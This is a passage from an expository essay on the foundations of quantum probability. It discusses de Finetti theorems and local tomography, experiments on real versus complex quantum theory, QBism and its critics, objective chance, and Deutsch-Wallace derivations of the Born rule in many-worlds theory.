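The real theory lacks *local tomography*. A theory has this property if the statistics of measurements on single components determine the state of the whole (*Limited Holism and Real-Vector-Space Quantum Theory*, 2010). Barrett and Leifer (2007), in *The de Finetti theorem for test spaces*, show that this property, with a few others, is enough for a de Finetti theorem that covers a much broader class of theories than quantum mechanics.

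Barrett and Leifer describe a system by a list of tests, only one of which an agent can perform at a time. Some tests may share outcomes, as quantum measurements do, and a state gives the outcomes coherent, noncontextual probabilities. For several systems, they assume that the probabilities for separate tests on each system completely specify the joint state, and that the choice of test on one system does not affect the probabilities for another. If the space of states for one system has finite dimension, every exchangeable state is then a unique mixture of product states in which all the systems have the same state.

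The theorem covers coins, quantum particles and even hypothetical devices whose correlations are stronger than quantum theory allows. An exchangeable collection of such devices never shows those correlations. Barrett and Leifer note that without their assumptions, testing one system might change the probabilities for another. The state of part of a collection would then not be well defined, so the agent couldn't define exchangeability. The order of the tests might also matter, as with two bits that always agree if someone reads bit 1 first and always differ if someone reads bit 2 first. Barrett and Leifer leave open whether a de Finetti theorem holds for theories with such systems.

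Weiss adopts the result for QBism and likewise calls local tomography a crucial assumption. Like the modified law of total probability, a de Finetti theorem therefore does not single out quantum theory. Requiring one does exclude some closely related theories, including quantum theory with real numbers.

### Can experiments rule out the real theory?

In a single laboratory, quantum theory with real numbers can reproduce the predictions of the complex theory. A complex number consists of two real ones, so we can write the real and imaginary parts of a state separately and add a two-level system that labels them, without changing any outcome probabilities. With several distant laboratories, though, this method turns measurements on one particle into measurements that also involve the shared label. Physicists found other real models for ordinary Bell experiments, but it remained unclear whether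 real models could reproduce every experiment of this kind.

In 2021, Marc-Olivier Renou and colleagues proposed a test with two sources and three observers. Each source sends one particle to the middle observer and one to an outer observer. The middle observer measures both particles jointly, and the outer observers each measure their own. Renou and his colleagues derived a limit on the correlations that quantum theory with real numbers allows, and complex quantum theory exceeds it. They assumed that the observers measure locally and that the two sources are independent, meaning that their joint state is a product.

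Experimenters have reported correlations above the limit for real quantum theory, as complex quantum theory predicts. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) lists two tests from 2022, one of them in an optical network. The sources need not be perfectly independent for these results to count against the real theory. *Partial independence suffices to rule out Real Quantum Theory experimentally* (2025) calculates how much quantum correlation between the sources a real model would need to reproduce the results, so it is enough to assume that the sources share less than this amount.

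Other physicists replied in 2025 by changing how systems combine, as *The Locality of Quantum Theory Does Not Require Complex Numbers* (2025) does. If we rewrite two complex systems with real matrices and take the ordinary tensor product, each system has its own substitute for the imaginary unit. A different product can treat the two substitutes as the same. The result is complex quantum theory in another notation, so it has local tomography and a de Finetti theorem. The theorem therefore depends on the rule for combining systems, not on whether the matrices contain imaginary numbers. *Locality implies Complex Numbers in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) objects that such theories need a nonlocal map, and so amount to real theories with hidden nonlocal degrees of freedom.

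Hoffreumon and Woods (2026), in *Quantum theory based on real numbers cannot be experimentally falsified*, defend the real theory with its ordinary tensor product. They argue that experimenters can observe only that separate measurements on two sources show no correlations, not whether the sources' joint state is a product. The absence of correlations implies a product state in complex quantum theory but not in the real theory. Ana's ρ₂ is an example, since separate measurements cannot detect its correlation. If experimenters require only that the sources show no correlations, the real theory can reproduce all the predictions of the complex one for every finite network. This also holds for experiments with several rounds of operations and measurements.

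The same kind of state that makes the de Finetti theorem fail thus protects the real theory from refutation, but this requires sources that appear unconnected to share hidden correlations. Hoffreumon and Woods suggest that these could come from a common early history of the universe. One can reasonably find that less plausible than independent sources, but the measured correlations do not settle which is right. The dispute continued in October 2026 with *Clarifications on the Experimental Status of Real Quantum Theory* (2026).

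### Is the theorem a fact about the world?

The theorem is mathematics and would be true in any world, but whether an agent should use a theory to which it applies may depend on the world. Caves and colleagues treat the theorem's failure in the real-number theory as a clue to what in nature gives quantum theory its structure. On this view, Ana's states are her own beliefs, but she does not decide whether separate measurements can reveal everything about a collection. This would give subjectivists an objective feature of the world that is not itself a probability.

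The experiments support this less firmly than they seemed to in 2021. If Hoffreumon and Woods are right, no result that agrees with complex quantum theory can establish that the world has local tomography. An experiment could still count against it, for example by finding two systems that pass every separate test for independence but turn out to be correlated in a joint measurement, in a way that complex quantum theory forbids. Subjectivists who rely on the theorem therefore rely on an assumption that an experiment could refute.

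The choice between the real and complex descriptions of our experiments matters less to an agent who cares only about prices. Both descriptions lead to the same bets, so Ana would pay the same for a ticket whichever she used. Even if she could measure only in the x–z plane, her prices for separate measurements would still have de Finetti's form. She would lose that form only for joint measurements, where her symmetry judgement would no longer imply that she could proceed as if every particle had the same unknown state.

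The subjectivists' account of tomography depends on the theorem, and in the real theory it would fail for a source described by ρ_N. But objectivists would also have to abandon the textbook account of such a source, because no single-particle state, prepared repeatedly, would produce the source's joint correlations. They could instead say that the source prepares one objective state of the whole collection of particles.

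## Two physicists who assign different probabilities

An uneven magnetic field deflects a hydrogen atom in one of only two directions because of its electron's spin. Suppose Ana and Ben see a hydrogen atom leave such a magnet by the upper path, and they have the same readings and notebook. Ana trusts the label on the magnet, so she is certain that the atom would give "up" along z and assigns it the pure "up" state. Ben believes to degree 1/4 that the magnet was wired backwards, in which case atoms on the upper path are "down". He therefore gives "up" a probability of 3/4, and his state has an arrow of length 1/2 along z.

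If Ben offers Ana a one-dollar ticket on "up" for ninety cents, she will buy it. She is certain of gaining ten cents, and he expects to gain fifteen. Both are coherent and both follow the Born rule, so no bookmaker can guarantee either of them a loss. But one of them may still be mistaken if this atom has a right probability.

### Facts and prices

According to Caves and colleagues, two people who agree on all the facts can legitimately assign different states, and even different pure states if their priors differ enough. They compare probabilities with lengths. A statement that a ruler is 0.3 metres long is true or false, and anyone can check it at least roughly, but nobody can check a probability of 0.3 that way. An experimenter can check whether the frequency in a long run lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and may have given that result a probability of 0.99 beforehand. The experiment then checks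 the frequency but not the 0.99, which is a further probability.

If the atom gives "down", Ana loses ninety cents and has to rethink her trust in the label. A QBist would say that her price was not false, because it was not a statement about the atom.

A frequentist can try to attribute the disagreement to a difference between experiments. Vervoort (2011), in *The interpretation of quantum mechanics and of probability*, considers a die that one person simply throws and another films until it stops. The second person gives a six a probability of 0 or 1 instead of 1/6. Vervoort argues that the numbers differ because throwing a die and filming it are different experiments, not because the two people have different beliefs. The same explanation works for the roulette players, since one of them had measured the ball. But Ana and Ben are considering the same atom in the same experiment, so a frequentist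 has to say that at most one of them is right. If a quarter of all magnets of this make have reversed wiring, 3/4 is the frequency of "up" among atoms from all those magnets, while the frequency among atoms from this particular magnet is 1 or 0. The frequentist still has to decide which of these collections the atom belongs to.

### The Principal Principle

Believers in chance can say that the atom has a chance of giving "up", whatever anyone thinks, and that Ana and Ben are each trying to match it. David Lewis's Principal Principle connects that chance with their prices. In the form that Caves and his co-authors use, it is

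Pr(E | C & D) = q.

Here E is an event, C is the statement that the chance of E is q, and D is any other admissible information, such as the results of earlier trials. If Ana knows that the chance of "up" is 3/4, she should price a one-dollar ticket at 75 cents even if the last ten atoms all gave "down". She may ignore the principle only if she has information about the outcome itself, such as having already seen where this atom landed.

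An agent who does not know the chance should average over the possibilities. Ben can say that the chance of "up" is 1 if the wiring is right and 0 if it is reversed. Weighting these chances by his probabilities for the two wirings gives ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. If he treats a long series of atoms as independent given the chance, the same averaging produces de Finetti's mixture. An agent can also reach this mixture without believing in chances.

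Caves and colleagues conclude that the concept of objective chance is unnecessary. They also consider it confused when applied to an ordinary coin. The result of a toss depends on exactly how someone throws the coin, so tosses with different results must differ in some respect. But if "heads" has the same objective chance each time, the relevant circumstances must also be the same. A subjectivist can say that the circumstances differ and that the agent can't tell how.

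This objection does not apply to the atom, because in standard quantum mechanics two atoms can have the same pure state and still give different results. Caves and his co-authors therefore rely instead on the argument about the machine with a particle inside, which someone who thinks all quantum states are objective can reject.

*Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (Brown and Ben Porath, 2020) surveys difficulties with the principle itself. Ned Hall thinks it is true by the meaning of the word "chance". Michael Strevens replies that, besides defining chance, one must show that the world contains something with which it is rational to coordinate one's beliefs. Wayne Myrvold thinks the principle is about our beliefs about chances, and would hold even if there were no chances other than 0 and 1. On Myrvold's reading, a subjectivist can accept the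 principle without accepting chances, but then the principle gives no reason to think that Ana or Ben is wrong about the atom.

### The same half-life everywhere

The more persuasive evidence for chance comes from laboratories. Brown and Ben Porath quote three philosophers who appeal to it. Donald Gillies notes that textbooks list decay probabilities beside atomic weights, and that physicists agree on both without betting. Tim Maudlin gives the half-life of tritium as about 4,499 days and says it would be the same if nobody existed to know it. David Wallace argues that if probabilities were personal, it would be hard to see how physicists could measure them or be wrong about them.

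These measurements have agreed less well than this suggests. Measurements of carbon-14's half-life from 1946 to 1961 ranged from 4,700 to 7,200 years, and physicists no longer use them. The more recent figure of 5,700 ± 30 years is an average over several laboratories, with weights that depend on how large each laboratory's systematic errors seem to be. For the neutron's lifetime, two standard methods still disagreed by four standard deviations when Brown and Ben Porath wrote. Physicists took this as a sign that something was wrong with one of the methods, not as a difference of opinion, which is how a believer in chance would expect them to react.

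Brown and Ben Porath answer that measuring a half-life still differs from measuring a mass. However many atoms the laboratories count, according to the theory, the observed frequencies could be a fluke. A thousand atoms could all outlast ten half-lives, although the probability is only 2 to the power −10,000. Physicists are confident that the frequencies they observe are typical, but this confidence is itself a degree of belief, so the objectivist relies on degrees of belief too.

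Subjectivists explain the agreement between laboratories by assuming that physicists start with exchangeable priors. Shared data then bring their probabilities together, unless their priors exclude the relevant half-lives. Gillies and Wallace object that this works only if the priors are suitable to begin with. Brown and Ben Porath call this a serious concern and do not resolve it.

The objection is correct, but it also applies to people who believe in chance. A physicist who was certain from the start that the half-life lies between 6,000 and 7,000 years would never arrive at 5,700, whether that certainty concerned a chance or a frequency. Both sides need suitable priors to learn. Believers in chance can say that a prior is suitable if it gives some weight to the true chance, whereas subjectivists can say only that some priors have worked well for people.

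### Two ways to get three quarters

Many physicists would prefer a compromise in which pure states give objective chances and mixed states express ignorance of which pure state a system is in. Caves and colleagues object, as they do in their discussion of tomography, that nobody can say how much of a 3/4 probability from a mixed state is chance and how much is ignorance.

Suppose a third physicist, Clara, also assigns the atom an arrow of length 1/2 along z, but for a different reason. She is sure that the wiring is right, but thinks that someone has mounted the magnet 60 degrees off the z axis, with either side equally likely. If she is right, the atom is in one of two tilted pure states, each of which gives "up along z" a probability of 3/4. The table below shows how the compromise view divides this 3/4. Its last row is another mixture with the same density operator, in which the atom leans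 24 degrees from z on one side or 114 degrees on the other.

| Possible pure states | Weights (ignorance) | Chances of "up along z" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down along z (Ben) | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 and 0 | 0.75 |
| Two states at 60 degrees (Clara) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At 24 and 114 degrees | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.96 and 0.29 | 0.75 |

If Ben learned which pure state the atom was in, his price would change to either a dollar or zero, while Clara's would stay at 75 cents whichever way the magnet was tilted. The price in the last row reflects partly ignorance and partly chance. Yet all three rows give the same price for every possible measurement on the atom. Caves and colleagues infer that if a density operator even partly reflects someone's knowledge, pure states must also be states of knowledge.

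An obvious reply is that the preparation settles which mixture is right. Opening the casing would show whether someone wired this magnet backwards or mounted it at an angle. Even without opening it, Ben and Clara could learn something from a second atom, provided that nobody touches the magnet in between. If the first atom gives "up" along z, Ben becomes certain that the wiring is right and that the next atom will also give "up", while Clara's price for the next stays at 75 cents. The density operator for one atom leaves out how the magnet was actually set up.

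This is a good reply for atoms from a magnet. It fails for some entangled atoms. Suppose Ana's atom has a distant partner, and the joint state, written as a vector, is

(√3/2)(up, up) + ½(down, down).

Ana's atom alone then has Ben's density operator, with an arrow of length 1/2. If an experimenter measures the partner along z, the result is "up" with probability 3/4 and "down" with probability 1/4, and Ana's atom takes the same state as its partner, which gives Ben's mixture. If the experimenter measures the partner along x, the two results are equally probable, and Ana's atom takes one of Clara's two tilted states. Before anyone measures the partner, the preparation favours neither mixture.

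Caves and colleagues ask when the state of the nearby particle changes if the two particles are light years apart. "At the moment of the other measurement" is not a complete answer, because in relativity observers who move differently disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Someone who believes in real states can reply that one of these observers is right, or that the nearby particle has no pure state of its own, its density operator is a fact, and all of the 3/4 is chance. In either case, mixed states no longer always express ignorance. The argument therefore defeats the simple compromise but, as with tomography, not the view that every density operator is physical.

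### What the critics find missing

Christopher Timpson is sympathetic to the QBist programme, and in *Quantum Bayesianism* he defends it against the charges that it implies solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind exists, and that it treats physics as a mere instrument. But he worries about explanation. Physicists often explain the properties of a large object by those of its parts and the laws that govern them. If assigning states to the parts does not describe them, it is unclear how such explanations work. Timpson himself supplies the best reply available to QBists, using ideas of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Objects could have causal powers that are more basic than any law, and quantum theory would then help agents anticipate what objects with such powers do. This gives QBists a possible picture of the world, but a general appeal to powers doesn't yet explain specific quantities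 that physicists can calculate, such as the energy it takes to remove the electron from a hydrogen atom.

Timpson's other worry is why collecting data should help people cope with the world. He considers a reply "of broadly Darwinian stripe", that people who collect data simply do better, and finds it unsatisfying. Simon Friederich, in *In defence of non-ontic accounts of quantum states*, thinks QBists have made the problem harder by denying that there is any fact about which quantity a device measures. They deny it for the same reason that Fuchs and Schack treat some quantum operations as degrees of belief. Friederich objects that physicists nearly always agree about what they have measured, and that without such a fact no experiment could give them knowledge of a spin or an energy. QBists can answer that the click of a detector is a fact for the agent who hears it, and that only its meaning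 for later measurements depends on belief. This gives Ana something definite to learn from but doesn't explain why she succeeds. QBists would have to say that every account of learning eventually leaves something unexplained.

Bacciagaluppi (2013), in *A Critic Looks at QBism*, raises a problem about sharing data. Suppose Ana and Ben, who are far apart, each measure one particle of an entangled pair, and their results agree whenever they meet to compare them. A QBist can describe this from Ana's side, treating her question to Ben as another measurement she makes. But scientists pool their data, and the theorems about agreement assume shared data. If Ana accepts that Ben had his result before she asked, the distant correlation is still puzzling. Bacciagaluppi concludes that QBists must either say more about data and agents or care only about one person's beliefs at a time.

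Berghofer (2024) reports in *Quantum Probabilities Are Objective Degrees of Epistemic Justification* that philosophers including John Earman have argued that QBism leads to solipsism. Berghofer replies that a theory each agent uses for their own expectations does not imply that there is only one agent. This answers the charge of solipsism, but not Bacciagaluppi's question, which arises because there are two agents.

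Brown and Ben Porath report another of Earman's points, about systems with infinitely many levels, such as the hydrogen atom. Suppose Ana is certain that the electron is bound to the proton, yet gives each of the atom's infinitely many energy levels probability zero. De Finetti would have allowed this, because he required probabilities to add up only for finite collections of events. But no density operator gives such probabilities, so in infinite dimensions Gleason's theorem needs the stronger requirement of *countable additivity*, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of events. A bookmaker who took a free one-dollar ticket from Ana on every level would be sure to win a dollar, but would need infinitely many tickets. QBists can adopt the stronger requirement as an idealization, or point out that a real experiment distinguishes only finitely many results. The problem does not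 arise for the spin of the atom. Earman accepts both degrees of belief and objective probabilities.

Barnum, who thinks that some state assignments are objectively correct, gives the example of a single photon that meets a polarizing beamsplitter, a device that sends light of different polarizations along different paths. A reliable detector on one path does not fire. In his view, any competent physicist then knows which polarization state to assign to the photon on the other path. Caves and colleagues hold that prior belief enters through the quantum description of the beamsplitter, but Barnum sees no need for such a description. He argues that physicists worked out what photons, polarization and beamsplitters are together, and that they can test a new beamsplitter using an exchangeable prior that does not depend on quantum theory. After a few such tests, only someone with very odd beliefs,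 or an irrational distrust of the optics company, would assign a different state.

But Barnum calls the state objective only in the sense that tomorrow's sunrise is objective, and someone with strange enough priors could doubt that too. QBists can accept this as a description of how firmly physicists agree. For Ana and Ben, the dispute is then mostly about the word "objective". Both sides would advise Ben to test the magnet. If it passes and he still insists on 3/4, Barnum would call him wrong, and a QBist would say that hardly anyone shares his prior.

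### Correct states that are not physical things

Others have tried to allow for a stronger kind of mistake without treating quantum states as physical objects. Friederich calls his version the Rule Perspective. On this view, a system has no true quantum state, but an agent can still assign a state correctly or incorrectly, given what the agent knows. The standard rules of quantum theory define a correct assignment, much as the rules of chess define a legal move. The quantum rules include the Schrödinger equation, which governs how a state changes between measurements, and the rule for updating the state after a measurement result. For an agent who has not yet assigned any state, Friederich adds the principle of maximum entropy.

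Ana and Ben know the same things, so by these rules at least one of them has made a mistake. If Ben had not seen which path the atom took, a different state would have been correct for him. These rules give Friederich most of what physicists want from objectivity, while keeping the advantage that Ana's measurement changes nothing far away. The weak point is the rule for the first assignment, which is also the one subjectivists most dispute. Schack and his co-authors showed with their tomography example that maximum entropy can lead to a product state from which the agent learns nothing.

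Friederich lets agents set their degrees of belief by the Principal Principle, but cautions that their bets should allow for anything that might disturb the system before it is measured. Suppose Ana measures one particle of a pair along z, gets "up", and assigns "up along z" to Ben's particle. Her probability of 1 that Ben will get "up" along z holds only if nothing disturbs his particle first. If he measures along x before he measures along z, he may well get "down" along z.

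Healey (2026), in *Quantum Measurement without Ontology*, also holds that quantum states and Born-rule probabilities are objective but not physically real. A quantum state has no location, energy, cause or effects. Healey compares this with mathematics, where the claim that there are infinitely many primes is objective because it follows by accepted standards of proof. Accepting quantum theory means accepting the Born rule as a standard for one's own beliefs.

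Healey rewrites the Principal Principle to suit this view. Lewis had tied chance and admissible information to a moment of time, but in relativity no moment is common to all places. Healey instead ties both to the situation of a possible agent, meaning a region of spacetime and the physical processes that could bring information there. Two physicists at the same bench share a situation, so the same state is correct for both, while a different state is correct for a physicist light years away whom no signal has reached. For Healey, the distant atom's state changes for each situation when the news could arrive there, so he doesn't need a moment common to all places.

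Healey argues that physicists treat states as correct or incorrect. He notes that designers of quantum computers measure how often a component fails to produce the intended state, and that Robert Laughlin shared the 1998 Nobel prize for a hypothesis about the state of electrons in a strong magnetic field. Healey also complains that QBists have rewritten the Born rule in a form that works only in finite dimensions, although physicists also use the rule in infinite dimensions. A QBist can reply that designers who correct errors are comparing components with their own expectations, and that a community can enforce a standard without making it true. Healey claims only that the standard is objective in the sense that the community enforces it. Its advantage over other standards is its record of success, to which QBists also appeal.

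Berghofer keeps most of QBism but replaces degrees of belief with degrees of justification. If the calculation gives a probability of 0.74 for a result, the agent is justified to degree 0.74 in expecting it, whatever the agent believes. Unlike Healey, Berghofer starts from the agent's experience and treats justification as independent of anyone's goals. One reason for the change is that few people have beliefs precise to two decimal places. A more serious reason is that Berghofer thinks QBism makes quantum mechanics impossible to refute. Suppose the theory leads an agent to be convinced of a result that then fails to occur nine times out of ten. This failure counts against the theory if its probabilities are meant to guide what the agent should expect, but not if they are only meant to keep the agent's beliefs consistent.

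QBists can answer that such an agent would be badly surprised and could give up the theory, as Ana would if her tetrahedron results fitted no quantum state. But Berghofer is right that nothing in QBism would oblige the agent to give it up. Berghofer's own proposal also has a gap. It describes the quantum state as an assignment that the agent makes to summarize past experience, and only the resulting probabilities as objective. Ana and Ben have seen the same atom take the same path and have summarized it differently. Unless experience determines the summary, each of them has an objective justification for a different probability. If experience does determine it, Berghofer, like Friederich, needs to supply a rule for deriving the quantum state from experience.

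### Beliefs about a real state

QBists hold that probabilities and quantum states are both degrees of belief, but one can accept the first view without the second. Caves and his co-authors infer the second from the first because they take a quantum state to be a catalogue of probabilities. Bacciagaluppi points out that it might also be something else. Physicists can describe the ground state of hydrogen without mentioning probabilities, as the state in which the atom has a definite energy. It could be an objective fact that the atom is in that state, like the way the weight is distributed in a coin. Ana could use this fact to decide what to expect when she measures the electron's position, and her expectations would still be her own. Subjective probability is therefore compatible with Bohmian mechanics, many worlds and other theories in which quantum states are real.

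David Deutsch combined the two in 1999, within many-worlds theory. In this theory, the quantum state of the universe is real and changes deterministically, and every result of a measurement occurs in some branch. Deutsch asked what a rational agent would pay for a ticket whose payout depends on the result. A simplified version of his argument starts with a measurement in which the "up" and "down" components of the quantum state have equal length. One ticket pays a dollar in the "up" branch, and another pays a dollar in the "down" branch. Exchanging the labels turns one ticket into the other, so an agent who cares only about the payouts and the quantum state should price them equally. Someone who holds both tickets gets a dollar in every branch, so each is worth fifty cents.

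For Ana's particles measured at 60 degrees, the squared lengths of the "up" and "down" branches are 3/4 and 1/4. Suppose a further device splits the "up" branch into three parts of equal length. There are now four equal branches, three of which pay a dollar, so by the same reasoning the ticket is worth 75 cents. Someone who counted branches would price the ticket at 50 cents before the split and 75 cents after. Ruling this out requires assuming that a split that changes no payout does not change the price.

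Unlike Gleason's theorem, the argument also covers two-dimensional systems. But it needs an assumption that Wallace named *measurement neutrality*, which is that the agent does not care which physical device carries out a given measurement. Noncontextuality follows from this, and Brown and Ben Porath doubt that a rational agent has to accept it. Wallace's 2012 version starts from more assumptions, but weaker ones.

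Deutsch and Wallace disagree about what they have shown. Deutsch holds that the probabilities come from the behaviour of rational agents and exist only there. Wallace holds that the squared lengths of the branches are chances, because rational agents should treat them the way the Principal Principle requires people to treat chances. Brown and Ben Porath object that Wallace assumes the principle and then finds something that fits it. They prefer Deutsch's view that the branches are real but the probabilities are not.

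Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold used de Finetti's theorem to study how an agent could learn from experiments in a branching universe as well as in an ordinary one. They remark that an agent with exchangeable beliefs who rules nothing out already has "implicit beliefs about chances", or about something that plays the same role. The agent acts as if the experiments had discoverable chances. Brown and Ben Porath note that Greaves and Myrvold leave open what these chances are. A subjectivist can answer that Ana's implicit belief is about frequencies. She is certain that the fraction of "up"s would settle down in an endless series, but she need not believe that anything makes it settle.

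In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that no derivation of the Born rule can succeed in many-worlds theory. They say that one cannot add the rule as an axiom, because branches are not among the basic things the theory describes. Nor can one infer it from past experience, since almost every pattern of results occurs in some branch and we have no grounds for assuming that ours will continue as before. That leaves arguments from rationality, such as Deutsch's and Wallace's. One cannot justify the kind of rationality they require by saying that people who follow it will probably do better, because "probably" has no meaning until the derivation is complete, and in some branches people who do the opposite succeed all their lives.

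Adlam and Barandes make a similar point about Wallace's use of the Dutch book. In some branches a freak event prevents the bookmaker from collecting, so the agent's loss is not guaranteed. Wallace can reply that these branches have tiny squared lengths. They answer that one may neglect such branches only if a short component matters little, which the derivation was supposed to establish. Hartle's argument from the frequency operator failed for the same reason.

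Some of this would also count against subjectivists in a single world. A bookmaker can die before collecting from an incoherent football fan, and nobody can promise Ana that updating her beliefs will benefit her. Subjectivists can answer that the Dutch book only illustrates a fault in the prices, and that Ana expects to do better by updating, even without a guarantee. Deutsch could say the same. He has more trouble with another of their examples, a jar in which 43 of 100 marbles are red. The 43 per cent is a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when someone is about to draw a marble. When Ana and Ben bet on their hydrogen atom, they disagree about which of two results will occur. In many-worlds theory both results occur, so Deutsch has to explain what they disagree about.
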